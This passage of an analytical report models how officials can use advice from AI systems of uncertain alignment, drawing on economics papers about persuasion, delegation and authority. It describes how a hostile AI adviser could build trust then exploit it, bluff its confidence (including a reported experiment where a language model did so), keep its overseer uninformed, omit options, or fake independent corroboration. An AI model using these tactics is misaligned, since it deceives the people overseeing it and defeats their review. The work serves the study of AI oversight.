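Misleading the official is harder when there are more possible answers. Suppose one of ten equally likely suppliers leaked a document, the AI knows which one, and the official can inspect only one. If the AI has a 20% chance of being aligned (*q* = 0.2), inspecting the supplier it names finds the culprit at least 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. If a hostile AI spreads its lies evenly over the nine wrong answers, the named supplier is still more likely than any other to be the culprit unless *q* is 0.1 or less. Dworczak and Smolin prove that, for *N* possible states of the world, the threshold above which the advice is useful always lies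 between 1/*N* and 1/2. It equals 1/*N* when the AI can tell all the states apart, as it can here.

A decider can therefore sometimes benefit from an adviser that is probably hostile. However, this result assumes that her decision is fine-grained enough for any piece of information to be useful. She can use a weak hint when choosing among ten suppliers, but often can't when giving a yes-or-no approval. For yes-or-no decisions, the required *q* is always at least one half, regardless of the number of states.

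### When the only choice is yes or no

The two-action case matters most for advice-only deployment. As before, a rejection yields zero. Every honest report the AI might make implies some expected payoff from approving, which may be positive or negative. Let *G* be the sum of the positive payoffs, each weighted by how often that report comes up, and let *L* be the same sum for the negative ones, written as a positive number. (In the models above, *G* and *L* were the stakes of a single approval. Here they are averages over everything the AI might report.)

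If the official follows an aligned AI, she approves only what she should and gets *G*. A hostile AI recommends exactly what she should reject, so following it gets her −*L*. Following the AI is therefore worth *qG* − (1 − *q*)*L*. If she ignores it, she can reject everything and get 0, or approve everything and get *G* − *L*.

When *L* is larger than *G*, rejecting everything is the better default, and following the AI beats it if *q* is above *L*/(*L* + *G*). When *G* is larger, she would approve by default, and following the AI beats that if *q* is above *G*/(*L* + *G*). In both cases the threshold is

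max(*L*, *G*)/(*L* + *G*).

She gains nothing by trusting the AI halfway. If she approves with probability *x* after an unfavourable report and *y* after a favourable one, her payoff is

*x*[(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*] + *y*[*qG* − (1 − *q*)*L*].

This changes linearly with both *x* and *y*, so unless there is an exact tie, she should trust either every report or none.

In our example, 40 of every 100 proposals are good and 60 are bad. The decider gains 1 for each good proposal she approves and loses 1 for each bad one she approves. The table compares three AIs that differ only in how well they can tell good proposals from bad ones. All figures from *G* onwards are per proposal.

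| AI | Good and bad proposals it would honestly recommend | Good and bad proposals it would honestly reject | *G* | *L* | Threshold for *q* | Value of following it at *q* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 and 20 | 10 and 40 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.75 | −0.02 |
| Better informed | 35 and 5 | 5 and 55 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.06 |
| Perfectly informed | 40 and 0 | 0 and 60 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.10 |

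At *q* = 0.7, the official should ignore the weak AI and obey the better-informed one. Obeying gains her 0.06 per proposal on average, but if the AI is hostile she loses 0.5 per proposal, because she approves the 60 proposals it should have told her to reject. She would lose nothing if the weak AI were hostile, because she ignores it.

Better information lowers the threshold and raises the loss because it adds the same amount to *G* and *L*. As the AI gets better at sorting, good proposals move into the recommended pile and bad ones into the rejected pile, which raises *G*. *L* rises equally because a misaligned AI can use the same information to recommend the bad proposals instead of blocking them. Approving all 100 proposals would lose her 20 overall, so *L* exceeds *G* by 0.2 however well the AI sorts them. As *G* and *L* grow, this gap shrinks in proportion, and the threshold falls towards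 one half.

Replacing the weak AI with the better-informed one raises a hostile AI's steering ratio from 0 to 1. The advisory margin falls from 0.02 to 0, because an AI that the decider always obeys gets the same results as one that acts directly. Dworczak and Smolin are cautiously optimistic about using AI in high-stakes settings if a human keeps final authority. In the two-action case, that authority protects the decider from an AI she has too little reason to trust, but once *q* passes the threshold, it no longer limits what a hostile AI can do.

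In some decisions, the threshold stays too high to meet however much the AI knows. Suppose only one proposal in 100 is good, and a bad approval loses nine times what a good one gains. For every 100 proposals, a perfectly informed AI can gain the decider 1 if it is aligned and lose her 891 if it is hostile, so she should follow it only if *q* is above 99.9%. As with the *p*/*t* ceiling, she is safest where good proposals are rare and mistakes do great harm.

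The result also changes if the decider can spot a fifth of the bad proposals herself, without the AI knowing which ones, and rejects those whatever it recommends. With the better-informed AI, her loss if it is hostile drops from 0.5 to 0.39 per proposal. The threshold also drops, from 0.625 to about 0.56, so it is rational for her to obey an AI that she trusts less.

If her private evidence can vary by degrees from strongly against a proposal to strongly in favour, the all-or-nothing rule no longer applies. Dworczak and Smolin show that a yes-or-no decision then behaves like the choice of a number in the earlier example, with a trust region that grows gradually as *q* rises. She treats even the most confident recommendation as limited evidence, which strong evidence of her own can outweigh. This works only if the AI cannot see her evidence, and in their model she should never share it. An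 official who drafts her notes in the same system that advises her is sharing her evidence with the AI.

### Limiting what the AI is told

The official might also keep information other than her own evidence from the AI. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies someone who decides how much an AI of unknown alignment may know. The AI in the paper chooses which patients receive a risky treatment, rather than advising someone else who chooses. The lessons carry over to an AI adviser if the decider follows its every recommendation, because she has then effectively delegated the decision.

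The designer of the system knows what share of patients the treatment would help, but not how to identify them. She can fix the number of patients the AI must treat, and she can limit how much its data reveal about any one patient. She then weighs the best case, in which the AI is aligned and the data are as useful as possible, against the worst case, in which the AI is hostile and uses the data to do harm.

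In one of their examples, the treatment would help 4/9 of patients, or 400 out of 900, and harm the rest by the same amount. The designer gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8. If she lets the AI see everything and tells it to treat 400 patients, it helps 400 in the best case and harms 400 in the worst. The weighted result is a loss of 100, so she would do better to treat nobody.

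Now she restricts the data so that the AI can recognise some patients who are certain to benefit, but cannot identify any group in which fewer than a third would benefit. She also cuts the number treated to 150. In the best case, the AI helps all 150. In the worst case, it helps 50 and harms 100, for a net loss of 50. With the same weights as before, she expects a net gain of 25.

The restriction works because an aligned AI choosing a few people to treat needs to know who will benefit, whereas a hostile one needs to know who will be harmed. Fudenberg and Liang prove that when a treatment is more likely to harm than to help, the designer should never limit what the AI can learn about who will benefit, but may want to limit what it can learn about who will be harmed. When the treatment is more likely to help, the reverse holds, because the AI is then useful for identifying the people the treatment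 would harm.

A fixed number of approvals helps less on its own. Fudenberg and Liang find that, with unrestricted data, each unit of best-case gain comes with one unit of worst-case loss. A quota would still help the official in our example. If she told the perfectly informed AI to name exactly 40 proposals out of 100, the most a hostile AI could make her lose would fall from 0.6 to 0.4 per proposal, and following the AI's advice at *q* = 0.7 would be worth 0.16 instead of 0.10. But the threshold for following the advice would also fall, from 0.6 to 0.5.

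Fudenberg and Liang also find that a designer who becomes more cautious should stop using the AI first for the groups whose outcomes are easiest to predict without it. In their example, the treatment helps 10% of patients over 75, 70% of those aged 40 to 75, and about 44% of the youngest group. The designer stops relying on the AI for the oldest patients first and the youngest last, because the youngest group's rate is closest to 50%, where treating and not treating are equally good.

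All this requires the designer to know how much the data can reveal. A more capable AI may find patterns she thought were not there, and the restriction would then protect her less than she expects. Fudenberg and Liang's model also covers only a single round of decisions. They leave open what happens when the designer can learn from the results whether the AI is aligned.

### Advisers that build trust and then spend it

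Economists have studied this question for human advisers since Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), which models a person deciding whether to trust someone whose motives she doesn't know. An adviser can show that it is reliable only through its actions, so it earns credibility by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. This gives even an adviser with opposed aims a reason to be honest for a while. Sobel's theory also describes when such an adviser gains more by using that trust to mislead her. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarize the usual pattern in this literature: the adviser first builds trust, then exploits it and destroys it in the process.

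A hostile AI can have an incentive to give good advice at first. Suppose it could gain 1 unit by misleading an official about a routine matter, or 100 by misleading her about an important one, and she will stop listening the first time she catches it. If it estimates more than a 1% chance that the important matter will come up while she still trusts it, it gains more on average by giving good advice on routine matters and waiting.

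This limits what she can learn from a good record, which is evidence of alignment only to the extent that a misaligned AI would have behaved differently by now. Suppose she starts at *q* = 0.5 and thinks that a misaligned AI would give good advice on routine matters 80% of the time, while an aligned one always would. Ten pieces of good routine advice then raise *q* to about 0.9. But if a misaligned AI would also always give good advice on routine matters, those ten pieces should have left *q* at 0.5.

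The adviser can sometimes lie without losing its credibility. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to insiders and financial gurus whose information is imperfect. Because an honest guru is sometimes wrong, the public can't tell a lie from a mistake, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without anyone ever becoming certain that he is dishonest.

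Greater capability can help the decider judge whether the AI is aligned. Suppose an official puts the probability that her AI is aligned, *q*, at 0.9, and the AI then gives her a wrong answer. Assume that a misaligned AI always reports the opposite of what it believes. If the AI's own judgement is right 70% of the time, she should lower *q* only to about 0.79. If it is right 90% of the time, *q* should fall to 0.5, and at 99% it should fall to about 0.08. The more accurate she knows the AI's judgement to be, the less likely it is that a wrong answer was an honest mistake. But she can only update *q* in this way if she later finds out what the right answer was.

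Reputation can distort honest advice as well. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models a decider who suspects that her adviser may be biased towards one option. Recommending that option makes the adviser look biased, and recommending against it improves the adviser's reputation, whichever option turns out to be right. An honest adviser who wants the decider to keep listening therefore has a reason to avoid recommending the suspect option. If the adviser cares enough about future influence, its advice conveys nothing. Morris concludes that letting the decider learn from past advice can help or hurt her, because it restrains a biased adviser and helps her to identify one, but can also make an honest adviser less frank.

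*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. A user with a series of tasks asks an AI how confident it is about each one, then either pays it a fee to do the task or does the work herself. She doesn't know how able the AI is or whether it is honest, and a dishonest AI cares only about fees. The paper proves that honest reporting by a dishonest AI is never an equilibrium in its two-period game. If the user expected honesty, she would attribute a failure to an honest mistake, so the AI could safely claim to be confident about tasks it expected to fail. The AI may also have a reason to understate its confidence when it expects to fail, because the user sees its performance only on tasks she gives it.

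They then put a large language model in the AI's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They estimate that its reporting eliminated 68% of the gains the user could have made from delegating. Of that loss, 71% came from information missing from the reports, so the user could not have recovered that part by being more sceptical. The model bluffed less than the theory predicts in the situations where bluffing would benefit it most, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate and how safe its reputation was. A model that judged both more accurately would have had reason to bluff more.

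### Is it rational to trust a capable AI?

A 2026 LessWrong post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, raises a similar worry without the mathematics. It argues that a very capable AI will have been right so often that trusting it is in the listener's interest, and that a lie will look just like the rest of its advice. People who imagine AI persuasion tend to picture a salesman, which the post argues is a mistake.

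The post imagines a politician whose AI tells him that his longtime adviser is undermining him. The politician once dismissed the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and his state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Now his chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent, a think-tank report faults the adviser's record, and constituents write in to demand what the adviser opposed. All three trace back in some way to the same AI. When the politician asks it for evidence on the other side, it gives him the weakest arguments available. The post claims only that an AI could get most people to accept something slightly outlandish, not that it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3, and it assumes that the AI is trying hard and that nobody has taken precautions.

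The two-action model supports the central step of this argument. At *q* = 0.7, obeying the better-informed AI is the official's best choice, but it also lets a hostile AI reduce her payoff by 0.5 per proposal. She has made no error that training or vigilance could correct. The politician may well be making such an error, because a Bayesian decider who knew that all his sources led back to one AI would not count them separately.

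The post also argues that people who distrust their AIs will lose out to those who trust them, because checking slows them down. In our figures, an office that obeys the better-informed AI gains 30 per 100 proposals over one that ignores it, as long as the AI is aligned or behaves as if it were. Competition could therefore drive out the cautious offices long before anyone learns whether the AI is aligned. If many offices use the same model, they have a 70% chance of all gaining and a 30% chance of all losing 50 per 100 proposals at the same time.

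The argument is weaker when extended from trusting some of an AI's advice to trusting all of it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows that for a person to be willing to hand an agent every decision, she must expect that she would come to share its preferences between possible actions if she learned what it believes and wants. This requires near-perfect alignment. Relying on the agent for one kind of decision can be rational even if its values differ a good deal from hers, provided that it is accurate enough. People rely on financial advisers in this way, even though the advisers want to earn fees that their clients would rather not pay.

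The politician has good evidence about his AI's advice on infrastructure, where a misaligned AI might have had little to gain by misleading him. It might have more to gain when he is deciding whether to dismiss an adviser who might contradict it. A patient misaligned AI would have given him the same good advice about the bill as an aligned one, so he can learn little from that experience about whether to believe the AI now.

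## What if the decider cannot check the advice?

The politician had to ask whether he could trust his AI because he could not check its claim about his adviser. If he could have found out the truth himself, the AI's aims would have mattered much less. A decider can protect herself by evaluating the proposal instead of its source, and the value of her final say depends on how often she can do that.

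*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, a company's shareholders have formal authority over its board but limited control. Top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects or none. The projects look alike until somebody investigates, and some are bad enough that neither person would choose one blindly. The boss has probability *E* of learning what every project would yield, and the subordinate has probability *e*. The boss's best project is worth *B* to her. In the simplest version, the subordinate's favourite project is also the boss's best with probability *c*, and otherwise it is worth nothing to her.

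Now put an official in the boss's place and an AI in the subordinate's. If she knows the payoffs, she picks her best project whatever the AI proposes. If only the AI knows them, it proposes its favourite, and she accepts because the proposal may help her and cannot hurt her. If neither knows, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*ecB*.

If the AI makes the decision, it picks its favourite whenever it knows the payoffs, and it follows her suggestion when only she knows them. She then expects

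*ecB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*.

Subtracting the second from the first gives the advisory margin:

*e* × *E* × (1 − *c*) × *B*.

The right to decide changes the outcome only when both know the payoffs and disagree about the best project. In that case, holding the right gets her *B* instead of nothing. If only one knows the payoffs, that one's choice is carried out regardless of who has the right to decide.

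We use *e* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.5 in the figures below. For the steering ratio, we also assume that her best project is worthless to the AI unless it is the AI's favourite too.

| Chance *E* that she can evaluate the options | Her payoff if the AI advises | Her payoff if it acts | Advisory margin | Steering ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.89*B* | 0.53*B* | 0.36*B* | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.725*B* | 0.50*B* | 0.225*B* | 0.67 |
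| 0.1 | 0.505*B* | 0.46*B* | 0.045*B* | 0.95 |

In the bottom row, the official signs every decision, but 81 out of 100 are proposals she could not evaluate.

A better-informed adviser does not by itself shrink the margin. At *E* = 0.8, raising *e* from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the margin from 0.2*B* to 0.36*B*, because an AI with the power to act would impose its own favourite more often. The steering ratio is (1 − *E*)/(1 − *cE*), which does not depend on *e*. In this model, the protection erodes when *E* falls. *E* would have to drop from 0.8 to below about 0.44 to cancel the increase in the margin.

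### Why a decider may check less

An official who doesn't investigate can still expect *ecB* from accepting whatever the AI proposes, so learning the payoffs gains her only (1 − *ec*)*B*. Investigating also takes time, and the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model stops when the effort of becoming a little more certain would outweigh the gain. *E* therefore falls as the adviser becomes better informed or more congenial.

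The size of the fall depends on how much effort checking takes. Suppose the effort of reaching a probability *E* reduces her payoff by ½*E*²*B*, so she chooses *E* = 1 − *ec*. With *c* = 0.5, raising *e* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers *E* from 0.75 to 0.55, but the margin grows from 0.19*B* to 0.25*B*. With *c* = 0.8, the same rise in *e* lowers *E* from 0.6 to 0.28, and the margin shrinks slightly, from 0.06*B* to 0.05*B*. So a rational official who knows *c* may check a lot less without losing much protection.

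She loses much more if she is wrong about *c*, because she chooses her effort based on her estimate of *c*, while the margin depends on its true value. Suppose *e* is 0.9 and she thinks *c* is 0.9 when it is really 0.5. She then chooses *E* = 0.19 instead of 0.55, and the margin is about 0.09*B* instead of 0.25*B*. So if an AI has earned her trust with good advice on small matters, she is likely to scrutinize its advice on large ones less.

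People check less when an AI sounds sure. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid about 1,500 people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and they saw OpenAI's GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave even odds. In a second experiment, showing people the AI's assessment reduced their use of outside sources from 69% to 63% of statements, and only slightly reduced the quality of their own information. The AI's probabilities were accurate on average, so people saved effort where checking was least needed. But a misaligned adviser could claim to be certain in the cases where checking would reveal that its advice was bad.

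An AI can reduce a person's effort so much that her employer would be better off without the AI. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted Aghion and Tirole's model to an employee who decides with help from an AI that shares the employer's aims. She works less hard because the AI will often supply an acceptable answer. In their worked example, if her favourite project is worth 80% as much to the employer as the best one, the AI must be able to identify the best project at least 80% of the time, or the employer does better without it. An employer might choose an AI biased towards projects the employee dislikes, to keep her doing her own research.

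The habit of accepting answers unchecked can also reinforce itself. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes trusting users who care mainly about output and find checking a burden. They come to accept answers by default, so they are slow to discover the errors that would have taught them to check. Hila presents this as plausible but has no data on how many users behave this way.

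### Too many proposals and too little time

Even a diligent official has limited attention. Aghion and Tirole extend their model to a boss who oversees several subordinates and finds additional checking harder the more she does in total. With the same cost formula as before, *c* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.9, an official with one proposal to review chooses *E* = 0.55. With ten, she chooses only 0.055 for each. Her margin per proposal falls to about 0.025*B*, so ten reviews together protect her no more than the single review did. An AI that becomes ten times faster at drafting proposals can therefore gain real authority without knowing more about any of them.

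When a boss is overloaded, her human subordinates put more work into finding good projects because she is less likely to overrule them. Aghion and Tirole find that some overload is always optimal for the firm. That benefit disappears if the subordinate is an AI that searches just as hard whether or not anyone overrules it.

Urgency has a similar effect. In another version of the model, the proposed product becomes obsolete after a fixed time, so each day the boss spends investigating is a day of lost sales. Suppose she has about a 5% chance per day of discovering the payoffs. By our calculation, she should approve at once if the product will last less than 20 days when *c* = 0.5, or less than 80 days when *c* = 0.8. An adviser with a bad proposal might therefore want to submit it late, but Aghion and Tirole point out that lateness could be a warning sign, which would lead the boss to look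 harder.

The adviser can also influence *E* by making its proposals easier or harder to evaluate. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who helps the boss investigate makes it more likely that she will choose for herself. He gains from this only if *c*, the chance that her favourite suits him, is greater than *e*, the chance that he learns the payoffs on his own. At *c* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.9, an AI adviser therefore does better if the human stays uninformed, and its incentive to keep her uninformed grows with *e*. Restricting an AI to advice can thus give it a reason to be obscure that it would not have if it made the decisions itself, because she could not then overrule it.

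### When her own judgement falls behind

The margin in this model is never negative, because the official overrules the AI only when she knows the payoffs exactly. Real reviewers overrule AI advice with less certain knowledge. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study put too much weight on their own information and would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI whenever its confidence was high.

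Leaving the final decision to a human can start to reduce accuracy as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people who saw GPT-4o's assessments and made every decision themselves would be right about 74.1% of the time, against 73.3% for the AI alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, and web access, the estimates are 83.0% for people and 86.4% for the AI alone. The later figures assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. On these estimates, human review raises accuracy by 0.8 percentage points with the older model and lowers it by 3.4 with the newer one. Both AIs were trying to get the answer right, so the figures don't measure how much harm human review would prevent if the adviser were misaligned. An office that judged its reviewers by accuracy alone would miss that benefit.

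The reviewer's aims may also differ from her employer's. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models this possibility, with an algorithm that informs a human who has private knowledge. A social worker, for example, might investigate too few reports of child maltreatment because investigating is a lot of work. Letting her decide a case helps her employer only if it would agree with each of her decisions once it knew what she knew. Requiring a human to decide every case can therefore make some decisions worse than if no human were involved.

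### Who writes the list of options?

The analysis so far assumes that an official who investigates learns about every project. In practice, she may look only at the options her adviser has listed. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI, warns that whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives people see can shape a decision without having the authority to approve it. It counts human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks and genuinely override the recommendation. But an official could do all this for every option on the list and still not know which options were left out.

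Suppose the AI leaves out her best project whenever that project isn't the AI's own favourite, and she would think of it unaided a quarter of the time. By our calculation from the margin formula, this cuts the margin to a quarter of what it was. At *E* = 0.8, with *e* and *c* as in the first table, it falls from 0.36*B* to 0.09*B*. Studying the list more carefully hardly helps, since even at *E* = 1 the margin is only 0.11*B*.

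Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers keep the right to sign off. The experiments test how far a user can shift an AI's recommendation by changing the circumstances she describes. Each of 20 business scenarios offered two defensible options, one closer to the values that developers train into their models. In one scenario, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can keep producing while monitoring the contamination or halt production to find the source. Park put each scenario to four models 50 times with neutral wording, and 50 times under each of three pressures: duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition from rivals.

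The table includes only scenarios in which the model favoured the option closer to its training when the wording was neutral. A reversal means the model chose the other option most of the time under pressure.

| Model | Scenarios counted, out of 20 | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 19 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
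| GPT-5 mini | 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

In a second study, the two versions of Llama ranked five groups by priority in decisions such as how to cut costs. Before alignment training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. After training, those figures were 28% and 42%. Its rankings were about as lopsided as before, but they favoured different groups.

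The models were small, and Park did not test whether they changed any human's decision. The pressures also all favoured the less cautious option, so a model that did not change its recommendation may have been giving good advice. Still, the results show that an AI's recommendations can reflect priorities that its developer set and that the user can barely shift, even if the AI has no hidden aim. An official who gets the same recommendation after describing her circumstances differently might conclude that it is sound, when it may only reflect how the developer trained the model.

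### Proposals that could do harm

In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, the boss accepts proposals she cannot evaluate only because they cannot hurt her. Suppose instead that the official loses *L* if she accepts the AI's favourite and it is not also hers. She should then accept a proposal she cannot evaluate only when *c* exceeds the earlier approval threshold *t*, which is now *L*/(*B* + *L*).

A rational official who expects harm can therefore keep a great deal of protection even if she understands very little. With *e* = 0.9, *c* = 0.5 and *E* = 0.1, as in the bottom row of the first table, and *L* equal to three times *B*, she refuses everything she cannot evaluate and gains 0.1*B* on average. If the AI had the power to act, she would lose 0.89*B*. The margin is 0.99*B*, compared with 0.045*B* when the AI's proposals were harmless.

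But she has to expect the harm. If she believes that *c* is 0.9, she accepts the proposals she can't evaluate because she expects each to gain her 0.6*B* on average. She actually loses 0.71*B* per decision, and would have done better without an adviser.

If the decider refuses everything she cannot evaluate, she also loses the half of the AI's proposals that would have helped her. Aghion and Tirole mention a less drastic option when the subordinate can prove what he knows. The boss can refuse to approve anything until he shows her evidence that rules out the harmful project. As long as she can verify that evidence herself, she can then approve his proposal without knowing which of the harmless projects is best for her.

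## What if the decider makes mistakes in reasoning?

A decider who can verify the evidence can still draw the wrong conclusion from it, and people often do. Some mistakes let an adviser exceed the *p*/*t* ceiling on approvals and leave the decider worse off than she would be with no evidence, neither of which was possible with a perfect reasoner. Other mistakes make her harder to steer than a perfect reasoner.

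### Which mistakes help the adviser?

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) extends Kamenica and Gentzkow's method to deciders who update wrongly. It covers any mistake that distorts the correct posterior in a fixed way, so that two pieces of evidence that should produce the same belief still do. The adviser works out what the decider will believe after each piece of evidence and redraws the graph of its payoff using those beliefs. A string pulled tight over the new graph again gives the most the adviser can gain.

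In the prosecutor's case, 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Suppose she updates her belief only half as far from her prior as she should. An incriminating result that should raise her estimate from 30% to 50% raises it only to 40%, and she acquits. To get a conviction, the prosecutor now needs evidence that would bring a perfect reasoner to 70%. He can therefore get only about 13 innocent defendants convicted alongside the 30 guilty ones, for a total of 43 convictions instead of 60. The judge is right in about 87 cases out of 100, while a perfect reasoner would be right in 70.

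The next table compares several mistakes. In each row, the prosecutor knows how the judge reasons and designs the single investigation most likely to make her convict. The figures are ours.

| How the judge updates | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Moves half as far as she should | 43 | 87 |
| Correctly | 60 | 70 |
| Moves one and a half times as far as she should | 69 | 61 |
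| Gives the base rate half its proper weight | 76 | 54 |
| Ignores the base rate | 100 | 30 |

The base rate here is the 30% of defendants who are guilty. A judge who neglects it looks at how well the evidence fits guilt and forgets how few defendants are guilty to begin with. A standard formula, due to the economist David Grether, gives her odds of guilt as

(*p*/(1 − *p*))^α × (*a*/*b*),

where *a* and *b* are the chances of seeing the evidence if the defendant is guilty and if he is innocent. Bayes' rule sets α to 1, and the last two rows set it to 0.5 and 0. At 0, evidence that fits guilt and innocence equally well leaves her at 50%, so she convicts on evidence that tells her nothing. De Clippel and Zhang cite several studies that found errors of this kind in real judges.

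The last three judges in the table fall below the 70 correct verdicts they would reach with no evidence, so persuasion harms them.

The judge in the first row is safe because of a fairly general result. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) proved that a decider cannot lose from persuasion if she always moves the same fraction of the way from her prior to the correct posterior, however many options she has and whatever the adviser wants. Her default action is the best one at her prior, so if a partial update makes her prefer another action, a full update would favour that action over the default even more strongly. She therefore switches only when the new action is better than her default given the evidence.

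That is good news if people under-react to AI advice, as the research on "algorithm aversion" cited by Pan and colleagues suggests they may. But the guarantee covers only under-reaction and assumes that the decider's prior is right. It also doesn't account for the good advice she wastes. A judge who moved her belief less than two-sevenths of the way to what the evidence justified would acquit all 30 guilty defendants, even if she saw conclusive proof against them.

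De Clippel and Zhang show that when an adviser wants the same action whatever the facts are, the more the decider under-reacts to evidence, the less the adviser can persuade her. Some other advisers can benefit from under-reaction. In one of the paper's examples, Abe researches a new venture for his manager and hopes to run it. If she becomes more than 80% sure that it will succeed, she will give it to Bob instead, so Abe keeps his evidence vague enough to leave her at 80%. If she shifts her beliefs only nine-tenths as far as the evidence warrants, Abe can tell her more without losing the job, and his expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.30.

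Some mistakes depend on what the decider hopes for. Augias and Barreto (2022), in *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, model a person who enjoys expecting a good outcome but suffers psychologically for straying from the correct belief. Such a person is easier to persuade to take a gamble with a high possible payoff, and harder to persuade to be cautious. They use this to explain why campaigns for preventive health care often fail and why financial brokers do well with optimistic clients.

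Suppose an official gains 1 from a good approval and loses 1 from a bad one, and 30% of proposals are good. With moderate wishfulness (0.5 on their scale), the probability of a good proposal at which she approves drops from 50% to about 38%, by our calculation from their model. The largest share of proposals an adviser can get her to approve then rises from 60% to 79%. At that maximum, she approves 30 good proposals and about 49 bad ones out of 100, which leaves her roughly 19 worse off than if she had refused them all. This error would help an AI adviser trying to get bold projects approved and hinder one trying to block them.

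### One source that looks like many

Correlation neglect, which means treating several reports from one source as if they were independent, helps an adviser more reliably than any of these mistakes. Suppose the prosecutor has a poor test that flags every guilty defendant and 95% of innocent ones. One flag should raise the judge's estimate of the probability of guilt only from 30% to 31%. The prosecutor presents the result 17 times, as if from 17 separate tests, but the results always agree because they all come from the same test.

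The judge knows exactly how weak each test is. But she believes the tests are independent, so she thinks the probability that an innocent defendant would fail all 17 is 0.95¹⁷, or about 42%. Her odds of guilt become (0.3/0.7) × (1/0.42), which puts her just above 50%, and she convicts. In reality, an innocent defendant fails all 17 tests 95% of the time. Out of every 100 defendants, she convicts 96.5 and reaches the correct verdict for 33.5.

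With more copies, the prosecutor can use an even weaker test. We calculated the figures below using whole percentages, except in the first row, which shows his original investigation.

| Copies of the test | Innocent defendants it flags | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 | Steering ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/7 (43%) | 60 | 70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 65% | 75.5 | 54.5 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 84% | 88.8 | 41.2 | 0.89 |
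| 17 | 95% | 96.5 | 33.5 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 99% | 99.3 | 30.7 | 0.99 |
| The prosecutor gives the verdict | | 100 | 30 | 1 |

With 17 copies, the advisory margin falls from 0.4 correct verdicts per case to 0.035, and the judge would do far better by acquitting everyone without hearing their cases.

A demanding decider is hardly any safer. As a perfect reasoner, the earlier official who saw one good proposal in 100 and wanted to be 90% sure could approve at most 111 proposals out of 10,000. If she neglects the correlation between tests, 133 copies of a test that passes every good proposal and 95% of bad ones are enough to convince her, and she approves 9,505. Her high threshold was her best protection when she reasoned perfectly, but now it only forces the adviser to produce about eight times as many copies as the judge needed.

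Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, proved a much stronger result. The adviser designs *m* signals in advance. The decider knows how informative each signal is on its own but treats them all as independent once the true state of the world is given. There are finitely many possible states, and her prior gives each a positive probability. For each state ω, pick any belief ρ_ω that the adviser might want her to hold when ω is true. The theorem states that a sequence of designs exists, one for each *m*, such that for every state ω and every ε > 0,

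Pr(her belief is within ε of ρ_ω, given that ω is true) → 1 as *m* → ∞.

So with enough signals, the adviser can give her almost any belief in each state, including the opposite of the truth. Identical signals are enough to produce the same belief in every state, which is the prosecutor's aim. To produce different beliefs in different states, the adviser needs sources that partly disagree.

Levy and colleagues illustrate this with an "evil" adviser that wants the decider to be wrong. In our version of their example, a supplier is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and the adviser wants an official to be at least two-thirds sure of the wrong answer. With one report, the adviser can succeed a third of the time. With identical copies of one report, its success rate must stay below half, because a report that favours "unsound" must appear more often for unsound suppliers than for sound ones.

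With three reports on whether a supplier is sound, the adviser can fool the official half the time. In half of cases, all three reports are right. In the other half, two are wrong and one is right, and the official sides with the majority. Each report taken alone is right two-thirds of the time, so an official who checks each source's track record separately will find nothing wrong. With ten reports, each right 60% of the time, the adviser can fool her two-thirds of the time.

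She reaches the wrong conclusion from the three reports half the time. If she understood how their common origin links them, she could be certain of the truth every time, because a unanimous verdict is always correct and the minority is always right in a two-to-one split.

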